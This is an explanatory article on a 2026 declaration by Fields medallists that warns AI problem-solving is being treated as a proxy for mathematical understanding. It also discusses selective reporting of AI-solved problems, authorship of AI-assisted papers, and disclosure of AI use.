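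On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (Tao et al., September 2026). Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The medallists accept that AI can solve important problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

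The argument is a version of Goodhart's law. When human mathematicians solved a famous problem, they usually had to find a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of progress in understanding. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and eventually taught it to students. AI companies now measure their models by the number of problems they solve, and that number can rise much faster than anyone absorbs the ideas behind the solutions.

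The medallists also object to hurried announcements because they leave too little time to write a proper paper, identify what is new in the method and cite earlier work, according to 刘 (2026), *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！*, a Chinese report on the declaration. Students lose something too, because teachers set problems largely to develop the ability to solve them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, with theorems and proofs as its residue.

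Mathematicians can study a machine's valid proof, extract its method and simplify it, as they do with difficult human proofs. But they may not have the time or incentive to do so once the problem counts as solved and the next announcement has arrived. So far the evidence for this risk is the judgment of experienced mathematicians rather than a measured decline in understanding.

Choosing which problems to report is another form of selection. Um Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, criticized studies that use AI to attack many problems at once and report the few it solves (정, 2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, a Korean news report). If a system solves 1% of the problems it attempts, a run of 1,000 will yield about ten papers, and their readers can't distinguish it from a system that attempted ten problems and solved them all. Publicity adds a further layer of selection.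 *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes how companies amplify such claims and the media repeat them uncritically, which distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for.

A paper's author list can hide who made the choices. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog had earlier named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result belonged to the whole company, not just the people "at the end of the funnel". That may be a fair way to share credit, but readers need to hear from the researchers who worked with the model to learn how the proof emerged from its other attempts.

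*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of how researchers used AI. The essay's own statement names the model, lists the tasks it helped with, such as checking facts and compiling the bibliography, and says that a human did all the writing. Such a statement makes the model's role clear, but when a model finds a proof, readers also need to know how the published result was selected. They could estimate a success rate from the number of problems attempted, the number of attempts at each and the method of choosing among the attempts.
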